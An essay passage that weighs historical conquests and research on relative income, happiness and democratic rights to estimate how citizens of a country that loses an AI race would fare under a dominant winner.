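Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Many historians think that it fell by around 90% over the next century or so. Smallpox, measles and other new diseases caused most of the deaths, often among people who had never met a European. Nobody planned these epidemics, so they are poor evidence of how a victor will choose to behave, though killing on that scale would have been overwhelming evidence if Europeans had done it deliberately.

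*Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2007) gives population figures for several islands that help separate the effects of disease from those of policy. Tahiti had about 24,000 people when Captain Cook visited in 1769 and only 9,000 to 10,000 by 1800. No European state ruled Tahiti in those years and nobody enslaved the Tahitians, so contact alone, mostly through disease, could kill more than half of a population. The number of Tahitians then held roughly steady for half a century and later grew.

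The Taíno population of Puerto Rico fell from about 60,000 in 1505, when the Spanish began to settle the island, to 14,400 in 1515 and 1,500 in 1530. More than three quarters of that loss came before the first recorded smallpox epidemic reached the Caribbean at the end of 1518. In those years the Spanish were forcing Taínos to pan for gold. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, some Taínos fled, and all the counts are rough. Still, people recovering from an epidemic need to plant crops and look after children, and forced labour left the Taínos little time for either.

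By the nineteenth century the United States was deciding what to do with the Indigenous people who had survived the epidemics. In 1830 the House of Representatives voted 102 to 97 for a law to move the Indigenous nations of the south-east beyond the Mississippi. In 1838 the army forced out the Cherokees, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps and on the journey. California's Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger killed many, but militias and vigilantes also killed thousands, and the state paid for some of their expeditions. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924.

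The Cherokees were not a military threat in the 1830s. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they had won a case in the Supreme Court. But the white settlers of Georgia wanted their land and had no use for their labour, and the settlers could vote. If the winner of an AI race wanted the losers' land or minerals but did not need their labour, the removal of the Cherokees would be a closer precedent than occupied France, even if the winner were a democracy.

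### Rubber quotas in the Congo

Needing the losers' labour can also make a victor crueller. From 1885 to 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State as a personal colony and let private companies collect rubber in large parts of it. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how two of these companies, Abir and Anversoise, made people work.

Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. As the vines near the villages ran out, men in one area had to spend about ten days in every fourteen in the forest. If a man fell short, the company's guards might whip him, kill him or hold his family hostage until he made up the difference. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 around a single trading post in July 1902. To prove they were not wasting ammunition, guards had to bring back a human hand for every bullet they used.

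Men who were always in the forest could not tend their fields, so famine followed, and sleeping sickness spread among already malnourished people. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because it depends on guesses about the initial population. It also includes deaths from disease and some from the years after Leopold lost control.

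The companies depended entirely on Congolese labour, but they had little reason to care whether the labourers lived. Their agents earned more when they collected more rubber, and the vines were nearly exhausted by 1905. An agent who expects to go home in three years doesn't have the incentive to keep villagers healthy that a ruler has when he expects to tax the same villages in 30 years.

The companies left in 1906, partly because the rubber had run out and partly because people in Europe had begun to condemn them. Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and announced a clean break. But *After Red Rubber*, a study of one forest district, found that violence by companies and soldiers continued there until 1914. Public anger in Europe probably helped the Congolese, but it came after most of the rubber had gone and did not end the abuse.

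Robots would remove the motive for this kind of cruelty, since nobody would take a woman hostage to make her husband do work that a machine could do more cheaply. Victors would have much less reason to enslave people whose labour has no value, although those people would also lose bargaining power, as Drago and Laine warn.

### Germany, Japan and Poland after 1945

The victors of 1945 treated the Germans harshly at first. American orders for the occupation barred steps to revive the German economy, except those needed to prevent disease and unrest. Official rations in parts of the western zones fell to about 1,000 calories a day in the winter of 1946–47. Farther east, Poland, Czechoslovakia and other countries expelled about 12 million Germans with Allied approval, and the lowest estimates of the deaths are about half a million.

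American policy toward Germany and Japan became milder as relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Washington issued new orders in 1947 that made German recovery a goal, and West Germany received about $1.4 billion through the Marshall Plan. The western Allies ended their occupation in 1955. In Japan, American officials drafted most of a new constitution, women voted for the first time in 1946, and the occupation ended in 1952, although the United States ruled Okinawa for another 20 years. Aid only partly explains the growth that followed. Germany and Japan still had skilled workers and experienced companies, and the United States let them sell their goods abroad.

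Many West Germans who survived the war ended up better off than they would have been if Hitler had won, though few would have expected this in 1944. In the terms of the race models, their enmity *e* was zero or negative.

East Germans had lost the same war as West Germans and had similar skills, but they were occupied by the Soviet Union. It dismantled roughly a third of the industry in its zone and took a large share of what the remaining factories produced. About three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and at least 140 people died at the Wall. By 1989 East Germany produced less than half as much per person as West Germany.

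The difference between how the United States and the Soviet Union treated defeated countries after the Second World War is some of the best evidence that it matters which side wins, even to people in countries like Kenya or Peru that cannot win themselves. But the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war and was much poorer than the United States, so it had more reason to take reparations and less wealth to give away, whereas AI would make either kind of victor rich.

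Poland had fought on the winning side, but it still ended up subordinate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet army drove out the Germans and stayed, and Moscow installed a communist government. This was better than German rule, because the Soviet Union did not plan to destroy the Poles as a people. But the economy grew slowly. Poland and Spain had about the same output per person in 1950, and by 1989 Spain's had risen about fivefold while Poland's had slightly more than doubled. Spain was a dictatorship for most of that time, so political freedom alone does not explain its faster growth.

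Revolts against Soviet dominance sometimes won concessions. Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising in East Germany in June 1953, but Moscow also agreed to end reparations the following January. In 1956, after protests in Poland, Moscow accepted a leader it had not chosen. Most of Poland's collective farms then broke up, and the Catholic Church got more freedom. In Hungary that autumn, the rebels tried to leave the Soviet alliance, and about 2,500 Hungarians died when the Soviet army crushed the revolt.

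Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe ended in 1989 because Mikhail Gorbachev was no longer willing to send in the army. Robot soldiers would not have changed this, because he never gave the order to intervene.

### Why fewer states disappear than before

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted state deaths, which she defines as cases where a state formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state. According to her article *The Return of Conquest?*, a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945.

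*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event history analysis to estimate how states' risk of dying changed with time and circumstances. It found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival. Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945.

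In *State Death*, Fazal gives much of the credit for the fall in state deaths after 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported. Lemke disputes this in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, a chapter of *How States Die* (2025). He looks only at the developing world, where he finds no fall in the death rate of sovereign states after 1945. He does find a fall among groups that held territory without being recognised as states, but the norm was never supposed to protect them. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) adds that large conquests have become rarer but small seizures of land have continued.

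During an AI race, Taiwan would be in much the same position as Fazal's buffer states, because both rivals depend on its chip factories and each would fear losing them to the other. If one rival won outright, it would no longer need to seize Taiwan before the other did. But a norm against conquest that depends on American power would not restrain a dominant China, and nobody could enforce it against a dominant United States.

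These studies count states, and a state can die without much harm to its people. Bavaria gave up its foreign policy when it joined the German Empire in 1871, and most Bavarians went on living as before. Poland kept a foreign ministry and a seat at the United Nations after 1945, so it did not formally die, but it could not have left the Soviet alliance. Conquest may therefore have declined partly because powerful states have found ways to dominate others without abolishing them, and a state that dominated the world through AI might never need to annex another country.

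### What conquest did to incomes centuries later

Economists have tried to measure whether conquest made places richer or poorer in the long run. This is difficult because conquerors may have picked places that would have become rich anyway.

Feyrer and Sacerdote addressed this problem by using wind patterns. In the age of sail, Europeans were more likely to find and settle islands with steady winds, but wind has little direct effect on income today. Across 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans, they found that each additional century as a colony was associated with about 42% higher output per person in 2000. The figure was 67% when they used only the differences in colonial history that wind could explain. An earlier draft, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006), found this benefit only for colonial years after 1700.

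Three other studies each compare places just inside the old boundary of a colonial forced-labour area with places just outside it. If incomes change sharply at the boundary but geography and culture hardly change, the forced labour probably caused the difference.

From 1573 to 1812, Spain's mita system forced communities in part of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, found that households inside the mita's old boundary now consume about 25% less than those outside, and that their children are about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. She traces the difference to land ownership patterns and a lack of roads and other public services.

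In the Congo, Lowes and Montero compared people on either side of the borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions. Europeans had drawn these borders along river basins before they knew much about the interior, so villages on either side were originally alike. People just inside the borders now have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, where the average is about five, and are about 26% less wealthy. Their village chiefs are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. But people whose families come from inside the concessions are more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because their ancestors had to rely on one another once the chiefs could not protect them.

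From about 1830, the Dutch colonial government in Java forced villages near its sugar factories to grow cane. Yet these villages have had more schools and better-educated people than their neighbours, both historically and today, according to *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017).

The Dutch needed factories, roads and railways to make sugar, and some of these remained useful after the Dutch left. Collecting wild rubber required almost no investment, so Abir and Anversoise left very little behind. By analogy, a country might eventually benefit if an AI-rich victor built power stations and factories there, but might not if the victor only shipped out copper.

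### Why these studies miss the conquered generation

Puerto Rico is one of the islands in Feyrer and Sacerdote's data. It was a colony for centuries and is fairly rich by Caribbean standards, so it counts as evidence that colonial rule was good for income. The calculation leaves out the island's Taínos, because almost none were left by 1530. Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge that they measure only "the standard of living of people currently alive on these islands", and that the Pacific islanders may have lost more well-being since first contact than their descendants have gained.

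Many of the people who now have the higher incomes are not descended from the conquered. Islands where settlers and imported slaves made up at least a tenth of the population early on have about twice the income of the others. Migration also complicates the findings from Peru. In *Migration as a channel of persistence* (2016), Carpio and Guerrero found that districts inside the mita boundary have 47% fewer surnames than those outside, which they attribute to past migration. If the families most able to leave did so, part of the poverty there today may reflect who stayed.

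The comparisons also leave out harm that both sides of a boundary suffered. Villages just outside the rubber concessions were still in Leopold's Congo Free State, so the 26% gap measures only the harm the companies added to his rule, not the total harm compared with life without him.

Even the most favourable result would hardly have helped the first generation. If the 42% gain built up evenly over a century and the conquered people received all of it, someone aged 30 at the conquest would be about 11% richer at 60. That is a small gain compared with the harm people suffered on most of these islands. Parts of central Java, for example, had famines in the 1840s, when the Dutch were demanding both labour and crops, and a survey of schooling today can't measure that suffering.

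These studies suggest that a conquest can go on hurting people for two centuries after it ends, or can leave something useful behind. They are most relevant to how defeat would affect a citizen's great-grandchildren, and they give very little help in judging the next 30 years.

Islands that were still colonies in 2000 had incomes about 95% higher than otherwise similar islands that were not. Some have chosen to remain colonies, as Bermuda did in 1995 when it voted by about three to one against independence from Britain. But the subjects of a dominant AI power might not have the option to leave that Bermudians had.

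### What separated mild rule from harsh

The conquered fared better under some conditions than others, and dominance through AI would change several of those conditions.

| Condition | Effect in past cases | What dominance through AI would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| The victor needs labour or taxes | Kept some Soviet prisoners alive, but led to hostage-taking in the Congo | Weaken it, both as a protection and as a motive for forced labour |
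| The victor fears revolt | Brought concessions in Poland and East Germany, but killings in Hungary | Weaken it |
| The victor competes with a third power | Helped to bring aid to West Germany and Japan | Weaken it, or remove it if dominance is worldwide |
| The victor wants the land | Led to the removal of the Cherokees and to Generalplan Ost | Weaken or strengthen it, depending on what the machines need |
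| The victor's ideology towards the defeated | Explains much of the difference between Poland and Denmark | Leave the beliefs alone, but strengthen their influence |
| Opinion in the victor's own country | Turned against the Congo companies, but supported Indian removal | Leave it alone in a working democracy, weaken it in a dictatorship |

Rulers' need for labour and fear of revolt have each both helped and harmed their subjects, so it is hard to say whether people would be safer under rulers who had neither. Fear of revolt, for example, has led rulers to make concessions to their subjects but also to massacre them. Automated repression would make concessions and most massacres unnecessary.

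The defeated would probably be worse off if no third power remained to rival the victor. The United States helped its former enemies partly because it wanted them on its side against the Soviet Union. Small countries have long played big ones off against each other. A third power also gives refugees somewhere to go, as West Germany did for three million East Germans. The presence of a rival seems usually to make a victor kinder to someone, but it can also do harm. Athens might have left Melos alone if it had not been at war with Sparta, and rivalry endangers buffer states.

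If these outside pressures disappeared, how the losers were treated would depend much more on the beliefs of the victor's rulers and on whether their own citizens could restrain them. This supports one part of the case for racing, because who won would matter more than in most past wars. But the winner would also have to stay decent after it won, and a country's treatment of others can change. American voters supported the Marshall Plan about a century after earlier voters had supported the removal of the Cherokees.

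How people feel about an enemy during a contest doesn't reliably predict how they will treat it afterwards. In a December 1944 Gallup poll, 13% of Americans wanted to kill all the Japanese after the war. Within a few years, the United States was feeding Japan and buying its exports. Hatred can fade quickly when the fighting stops and leaders have a use for the other side. Nazi contempt for Slavs was different because the government had based its plans for the future on it.

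None of these conditions has been tested in isolation. In West Germany after 1947, the victor was a democracy, faced a powerful rival, did not want the land and had no lasting ideological hatred of Germans. Any of these might explain the mild occupation. With so few comparable cases, nobody can say how much each contributed, or what would have happened if only one had been missing.

### Conquests without a rival in sight

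The best-known conquests are a poor sample. People remember Carthage because Rome destroyed it, while hundreds of towns that surrendered and paid taxes to a new ruler have left little trace. This makes defeat look deadlier than it usually was. There is also a bias in the other direction, because peoples who died out left few records of their own.

Optimists are also selective when they cite West Germany and Japan, the usual evidence that Americans are generous victors. The United States occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934, and its marines revived an old system of forced labour to build roads and killed several thousand Haitians who rebelled. Haiti had no industry to restore, and no rival was competing for its loyalty as the Soviet Union later competed for Germany's.

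No state has ever dominated the whole world so completely that nobody could challenge it. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and made about half of the world's manufactured goods. It did not use this position to conquer anyone, which is mildly encouraging. But it had few bombs, its soldiers wanted to go home, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, so American leaders never had to decide what to do with a world that could not resist them.

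Victors have had that kind of power in small places. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, where about 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori had a long-standing law against killing. They met and decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands. The Māori killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left, after years of forced labour and disease.

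The Moriori could not fight back or call on anyone for help, and their offer to share made no difference. But the Māori had themselves lost their homes in a war, and they wanted land, food and servants. A state with superintelligence could have all of these without taking them from anyone. The Moriori's fate shows that a people who pose no threat may still not be safe, but it isn't evidence of how a conqueror behaves when it already has everything it wants.

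## Whether being far poorer than the winners cancels the gain

In Drexler's example of 1,000-fold growth, a schoolteacher in the losing bloc ends up 20 times richer. A schoolteacher in the winning bloc who used to earn the same ends up 1,980 times richer and now has 99 times the first teacher's income.

The gap could hurt her in two ways. She might mind it, as people often mind earning less than a colleague who does the same job. Or the winners might outbid her for things she needs, such as housing, which would harm her even if she never thought about them.

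### A formula for comparison

Economists often describe the first kind of harm with a formula like this:

*u* = ln *c* − *β* ln *r*

*u* is how well off a person feels, *c* is her own consumption, *r* is the consumption of the people she compares herself with, and *β* is the weight she gives to the comparison (not the *β* in Sytsma's model). If *β* is 0, other people's consumption doesn't affect how well off she feels. If *β* is 1, she cares only about the ratio between her consumption and theirs, so doubling everybody's consumption would not make her feel better off. *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility* (Clark, Frijters and Shields, 2008) uses separate weights for income and relative income, and its formula is the same as this one when the two weights add up to 1.

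A 20-fold rise in the schoolteacher's consumption adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to how well off she feels. If she compares herself with the winners, their 1,980-fold rise subtracts *β* × ln 1,980, or about 7.6*β*. So she feels worse off than before if *β* is above about 0.39 (3.0/7.6).

If she compares herself with others in her own country, who have also become 20 times richer, the change is (1 − *β*) × ln 20, which is a gain for any *β* below 1. For both cases, the table gives the multiple of her old income that would feel the same to her if nobody else's income had changed.

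| Weight of comparison (*β*) | She compares herself with the winners | She compares herself with compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 20 | × 20 |
| 0.2 | × 4.4 | × 11 |
| 0.39 | × 1.0 | × 6.2 |
| 0.5 | × 0.45 | × 4.5 |
| 0.8 | × 0.05 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | × 0.01 | × 1 |

She might also compare her life with what it used to be. She would then feel the whole 20-fold gain at first, but the feeling would fade as she got used to being rich. In one version of the formula that Clark and colleagues discuss, people judge their income against their own average over the past three years. Under that version, she would feel only the gains in the right-hand column three years after her income jumped.

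With a *β* of 0.8, a teacher who compared herself with the winners would feel as if she had lost 95% of her income, even though she had become 20 times richer. That is hard to believe, and the formula probably stops holding before the gap gets this large. In the formula, every doubling of the winners' income hurts as much as the one before. But a woman who minds that her neighbour earns twice as much as she does may not care whether strangers abroad have become 1,000 or 2,000 times richer. Researchers have mostly studied much smaller gaps, so nobody knows how people would feel about a 99-fold one.

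But the benefit of her own consumption may also level off. In one of their graphs, Clark and colleagues assume that it approaches a ceiling, while status keeps its value however rich people become. If the schoolteacher is now halfway to that ceiling, becoming 20 times richer would take her 95% of the way. She would then feel worse off if the weight on status was more than about a tenth of the weight on consumption. In the logarithmic version, the threshold is about two thirds.

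Some evidence suggests that happiness keeps rising with income, at least at the incomes people have now. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed reports of how 33,391 employed Americans felt during the day. For most of them, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, although it levelled off above about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth. But a 20-fold rise would take a teacher from $60,000 to $1.2 million a year, and very few people in any survey earn that much.

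### How much people mind

Some of the best-known studies put *β* close to 1. Clark and Andrew Oswald studied about 5,000 British workers in the 1990s and found that a rise in the estimated pay of similar people lowered a worker's job satisfaction as much as a rise in the worker's own pay raised it. Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched about 9,000 Americans to average earnings in their local area and found that a rise in neighbours' earnings went with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. John Helliwell and Haifang Huang got a similar result in Canada. If these estimates are right, making everyone in the schoolteacher's country 20 times richer would barely improve how she feels, even if she ignored the winners.

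They may exaggerate how much people mind, because living among richer people can also mean higher rents, better parks or a hint that one's own income will soon rise. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) tries to allow for these possibilities with American data. It finds that having rich people in one's own ZIP code goes with greater well-being, while having them in the wider metropolitan area goes with less. An unsigned online analysis, *Reference Income & Well-Being*, uses 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017, in which Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10. Middle earners rated their lives 0.13 points lower in the richest tenth of counties than in the poorest tenth, but low earners rated theirs 0.06 points higher. Nobody has peer-reviewed this analysis, but if it is right, middle earners mind rich neighbours more than low earners do.

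Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this more directly in the 1990s. They asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary societies. In one, they would earn $50,000 and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. About half chose the lower income. The formula implies that anyone who made that choice has a *β* above one third, so half of this group may have been fairly close to the 0.39 at which a 20-fold gain stops feeling like a gain.

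The survey may overstate how much people care about status, because respondents didn't actually have to give up $50,000 for it and Harvard may attract people who care about status. Respondents also cared much more about earning more than others than about having more holiday. This is encouraging for losers freed from work by AI, who could enjoy their free time even if the winners had just as much.

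An experiment at the University of California gives better evidence that knowing about a gap can hurt. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random group of employees about a new website that listed everyone's salary, then surveyed both them and employees they had not told. About 6,400 people answered. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the employees told about the site were less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to look for another job than those not told. Learning about the site did not make better-paid employees more satisfied.

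The experiment did not change anyone's salary or rent, so Card and colleagues come closer than Luttmer does to isolating the effect of comparison. But a lecturer who learns that the person in the next office earns more may conclude that her employer is treating her unfairly, or that she could earn more elsewhere. People are unlikely to react the same way to the income of a foreigner whose country won an AI race, unless they think that country won unfairly.

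Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Ravallion and Lokshin (2010), in *Who cares about relative deprivation?*, studied Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world, using a survey of about 11,000 households that asked people about their own lives and how well their friends and neighbours were doing. Having less than others was not the main concern for most of them, but it was for those who were comparatively well off, including in the cities. A Malawian farmer might therefore welcome a 20-fold rise in income without caring much that the winners had far more. But the rise would also make him richer than most of the Malawians who did care, and he might then start to care too.

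### Whether growth makes countries happier

If people's happiness depends heavily on how their incomes compare with others', making a whole country richer should do little to make its people happier, because the incomes they compare themselves with rise too. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness hardly rises as countries grow richer. American income per person almost doubled between 1973 and 2004, for example, while average happiness showed essentially no trend.

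Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, dispute this. A person who gets a raise gains both consumption and status, but if everyone in the country gets the same raise, they gain only consumption. With a high *β*, the link between income and happiness should therefore be much weaker between countries and over time than within a country. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the link was about equally strong in all three cases and found no income above which it disappeared. This suggests that people pay little attention to how their compatriots are doing. They attribute Easterlin's result to scarce and unreliable surveys, but admit that their own estimates of changes over time are quite uncertain.

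The newest defence of Easterlin is *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026), by his former co-author O'Connor. O'Connor accepts that richer countries are happier at any given moment, but thinks many critics have confused long-run growth with booms and recessions. People become unhappy in a recession and recover afterwards, so growth seems to raise happiness when it only restores it. He therefore wants researchers to compare trends in income and happiness over at least ten years. In a 2022 study of up to 123 countries, he and Easterlin found no statistically significant link between these trends in either rich or poor countries. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet life satisfaction fell.

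Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate implies that a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point on a ten-point scale. That extra growth would make it about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been. Multiplying by 2.7 three times gives roughly a 20-fold rise, so at the same rate a 20-fold rise would increase happiness by about three points, an enormous improvement. O'Connor offers the estimate as evidence that growth does little, but the effect may not be negligible for growth on the scale Drexler imagines. Most of their other estimates are lower, and extending any of them to a 20-fold rise is a guess.

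O'Connor cites research which found that happiness was more likely to rise with economic growth where inequality was not increasing and people continued to trust one another. He thinks full employment and a safety net do more for happiness than growth does. If AI made the losers 20 times richer but left most of them without jobs or secure incomes, they might well be no happier.

### Comparing oneself with foreigners

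These studies mostly measure how people compare themselves with others in their own country, so they are less useful for predicting how the losers would feel about the winners. If everyone compared themselves with the same rich Americans, the comparison would lower happiness everywhere at once, and a survey of many countries in a single year would not show this effect. Stevenson and Wolfers could then find the same link between income and happiness within countries as across them, even if people minded foreign wealth a great deal. The effect would appear as a gradual fall in happiness as the rest of the world got richer. But O'Connor says average happiness has risen in most countries with long records. Better health and other improvements might be hiding an effect of foreign wealth, but that effect is probably not very strong.

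Most people seem to compare themselves with others who live near them. When John Knight and Lina Song surveyed 9,200 households in China, about 70% of the rural respondents said they compared themselves with people in their own village. Those who thought their income was much above the village average were about one point happier, on a scale from zero to four, than those who thought it was much below. In Luttmer's study, neighbours' earnings affected people more if they often socialised with their neighbours.

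People can nevertheless follow the lives of foreigners they never meet. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden were out of range, so researchers could compare the two groups. Walter Hyll and Lutz Schneider found that people in areas with Western television wanted more material goods. But Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, using secret surveys by the East German authorities, found that Western television made East Germans, who watched it mainly for entertainment, more satisfied with life in their country. Seeing how much better others lived may have made them want more without making them miserable.

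After Germany reunified in 1990, East Germans shared a country with much richer West Germans. Between 1991 and 2002, East Germans' real incomes and life satisfaction both rose substantially. Frijters, Shields and Haisken-DeNew estimated that higher incomes accounted for a third or more of the increase in satisfaction. Part of the increase was a recovery from the first year after reunification, when many people lost their jobs and satisfaction fell. East Germans were also catching up with the West, whereas the losers in Drexler's example would be getting richer while falling further behind. So the German case shows that people can become happier while living beside much richer people, but it does not test what happens when the gap keeps growing.

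Clark and colleagues suggest that people also enjoy living in a country that is doing well compared with others. This could explain why happiness rises after a year of strong growth but not over decades in which every country grows. They compare the pursuit of growth to an arms race, since one country can rise in rank only if another falls. O'Connor's explanation is instead that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so recessions hurt more than growth helps. If Clark and colleagues are right, being 99 times poorer than the winners could upset even people who would not otherwise envy them.

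Comparing oneself with the winners strengthens the case for racing less than one might expect. The schoolteacher in the earlier example valued staying alive on her present income as much as 20 doublings of it, which gave her an enmity *e* of 0.21. Suppose she also compares herself with the winners, with a *β* of 0.5. Losing would then feel worse than her life today, but winning would also be less satisfying, because everyone around her would be as rich as she was. Her *e* rises only to 0.26, just below the 0.27 threshold for racing. Her *β* would have to be nearly 0.6 for her *e* to cross it.

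If she compares herself only with her compatriots, the same *β* of 0.5 lowers her *e* to 0.13, because she gets used to whatever everyone around her has, whether her side wins or loses. So two citizens who both care a lot about status can still disagree about racing because they compare themselves with different people.

### Land and other things that stay scarce

Even someone who felt no envy could lose out if the winners wanted to buy the same things she did. The economist Fred Hirsch popularised the term "positional goods" for things that growth cannot provide to everyone, such as a quiet house near the centre of London or a place at the most prestigious university. AI might build many more houses, but it could not fit them all near the centre of London.

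Suppose both blocs always spend the same share of their income on land, and the losers rent all their land. If total income rises 1,000-fold and the amount of land stays the same, rents also rise 1,000-fold. The schoolteacher, who is 20 times richer, can then rent only a fiftieth as much land as before, though she can buy 20 times as much of everything else. On the logarithmic scale, she is worse off overall if she spends more than about 43% of her income on land.

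Most people spend much less than that. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, but much of that pays for the building rather than the land. A tenant in an expensive city could still lose out, while a homeowner could stay or sell at a very high price. The winners might also have little interest in her town, particularly if they could build pleasant cities elsewhere. If they respected her country's laws, her government could keep them out by restricting foreign buyers, as Denmark does with holiday homes.

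Other harms from inequality would matter less if everyone were rich. For example, the winners might hire the best doctors away from the losing country, but an AI that could diagnose and treat disease as well as those doctors could serve any number of patients. AI could not replace things people value because a particular human provides them. A famous pianist can give only a limited number of concerts, and the winners could buy all the tickets.

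Low status may also make people ill. Michael Marmot and his colleagues followed more than 17,000 male civil servants in London and found that men in the lowest grade were about three times as likely to die within ten years as men in the highest. None of them was destitute, and differences in smoking and blood pressure explained only part of the gap. Some researchers blame the stress of having little control at work. But these men dealt with their superiors every day, while most of the losers would never meet the winners. The economist Angus Deaton reviewed the wider evidence in 2003 and concluded that poverty damages health, but he found no good evidence that income inequality does so by itself. If the winners shared their medicine, the losers would probably live much longer than people do now.

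Unequal bargaining power is more likely to last, because it depends partly on how many times richer one side is than the other. A company with 99 times its opponent's resources can hire better lawyers, wait longer for a deal and buy any firm that might compete with it. Being rich would give the losers some protection, since people with savings can refuse a bad offer much more easily than people who need the money for food. Savings would help the schoolteacher in a dispute over her house or her salary, but not if the winner controlled the only supply of something she needed, such as her town's electricity.

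## What people lose when they are rich but ruled by others

Suppose the winner of an AI race leaves the electricity on, and the schoolteacher in the losing country does become 20 times richer. She still cannot vote out the people who decide how she lives. The winner might later take back what it gave her. Even if it never did, she might dislike having no say. Some philosophers also think the winner would wrong her just by having so much power over her, even if she didn't mind.

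### Wealth that the ruler can take back

The economist Amartya Sen has claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine. A famine usually threatens a small part of the population, and a government can often prevent it by paying people to do public works so that they can buy food. Rulers won't go hungry themselves, but elections and a free press give them a strong reason to act in time. Without elections and a free press, they may not even hear how bad things are.

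Sen's examples include people under foreign rule. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain governed India, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although Ireland belonged to the richest state in the world and sent about 100 members to its parliament. British members outnumbered them by more than five to one, so a small share of the seats in a parliament controlled by another country may not protect people much.

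Critics reply that elections do not always prevent famine. At least several hundred people starved in Malawi in 2002 under an elected government. Alex de Waal, who studies famines, argues that India avoided them because its politicians came to treat famine as an unforgivable failure, which does not happen in every democracy. Sen himself points out that democracy does less about ordinary malnutrition, which rarely makes the news.

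Studies also disagree about whether democracy improves health. Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same African mothers before and after their countries became democratic, and found that infant deaths fell by about 12%. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found in 2019 that adult life expectancy, leaving out HIV, was about 3% higher ten years after a country became a democracy. But Michael Ross found little or no effect on child deaths once he accounted for autocracies that had done well on health, which are often missing from international data.

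A very rich winner could provide the losers with food and medical care for almost nothing, so voters would not need to force it to cut other spending. But it might stop caring about the losers, or never notice that a policy was hurting them. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there were a 1% chance each year that the winner withdrew its support, the chance of this happening within 30 years would be 26%. At 3% a year, it would be 60%. These yearly chances are invented. The schoolteacher's own government could also cut her income, but she and her neighbours could try to vote it out.

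### Whether people enjoy having a say

Switzerland makes it possible to separate the pleasure of having a say from the benefits of good government. Its 26 cantons give citizens different rights to propose laws and call referendums, while foreign residents live under the same laws without those rights. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with how more than 6,000 residents had rated their satisfaction with life out of 10 in the early 1990s.

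Citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners in cantons with weaker rights, and 0.80 points more satisfied in cantons with stronger rights. If foreigners benefit from good government as much as citizens do, the extra 0.25 points should come from having the rights. After allowing for income, health and other differences, Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights to having the rights. They found no clear benefit from actually voting, so people may like knowing that they could vote, even if they usually don't.

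The difference in rights alone made citizens of Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest rights, 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied than citizens of Geneva, which had the weakest. Being in the highest income group instead of the lowest added only 6.5 points.

In the earlier example, the schoolteacher's enmity *e* was 0.21, because victory would have made her even richer. For it to exceed 0.27, the level above which racing was favoured, being ruled by others would have to feel as bad as losing about 70% of her income. Taken literally, Frey and Stutzer's estimate is at least that large. They found that the difference in rights mattered 1.4 times as much as the difference between the lowest income group, which earned less than 2,000 francs a month, and the highest, which earned more than 5,000.

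Later studies give good reason not to take it literally. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer Swiss data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language. Frey and Stutzer had controlled for language too, so their result may have depended on the survey they used. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) also found very little evidence for the theory behind their result.

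The foreigners in Frey and Stutzer's survey lived in a rich country under a government they could not vote for. The average for all residents was 8.2, which implies that foreigners averaged roughly 7.5. Living without a vote evidently didn't make most of them miserable. But they had usually chosen to come, could go home, and had independent courts to protect them, advantages that the losers of an AI race might not have.

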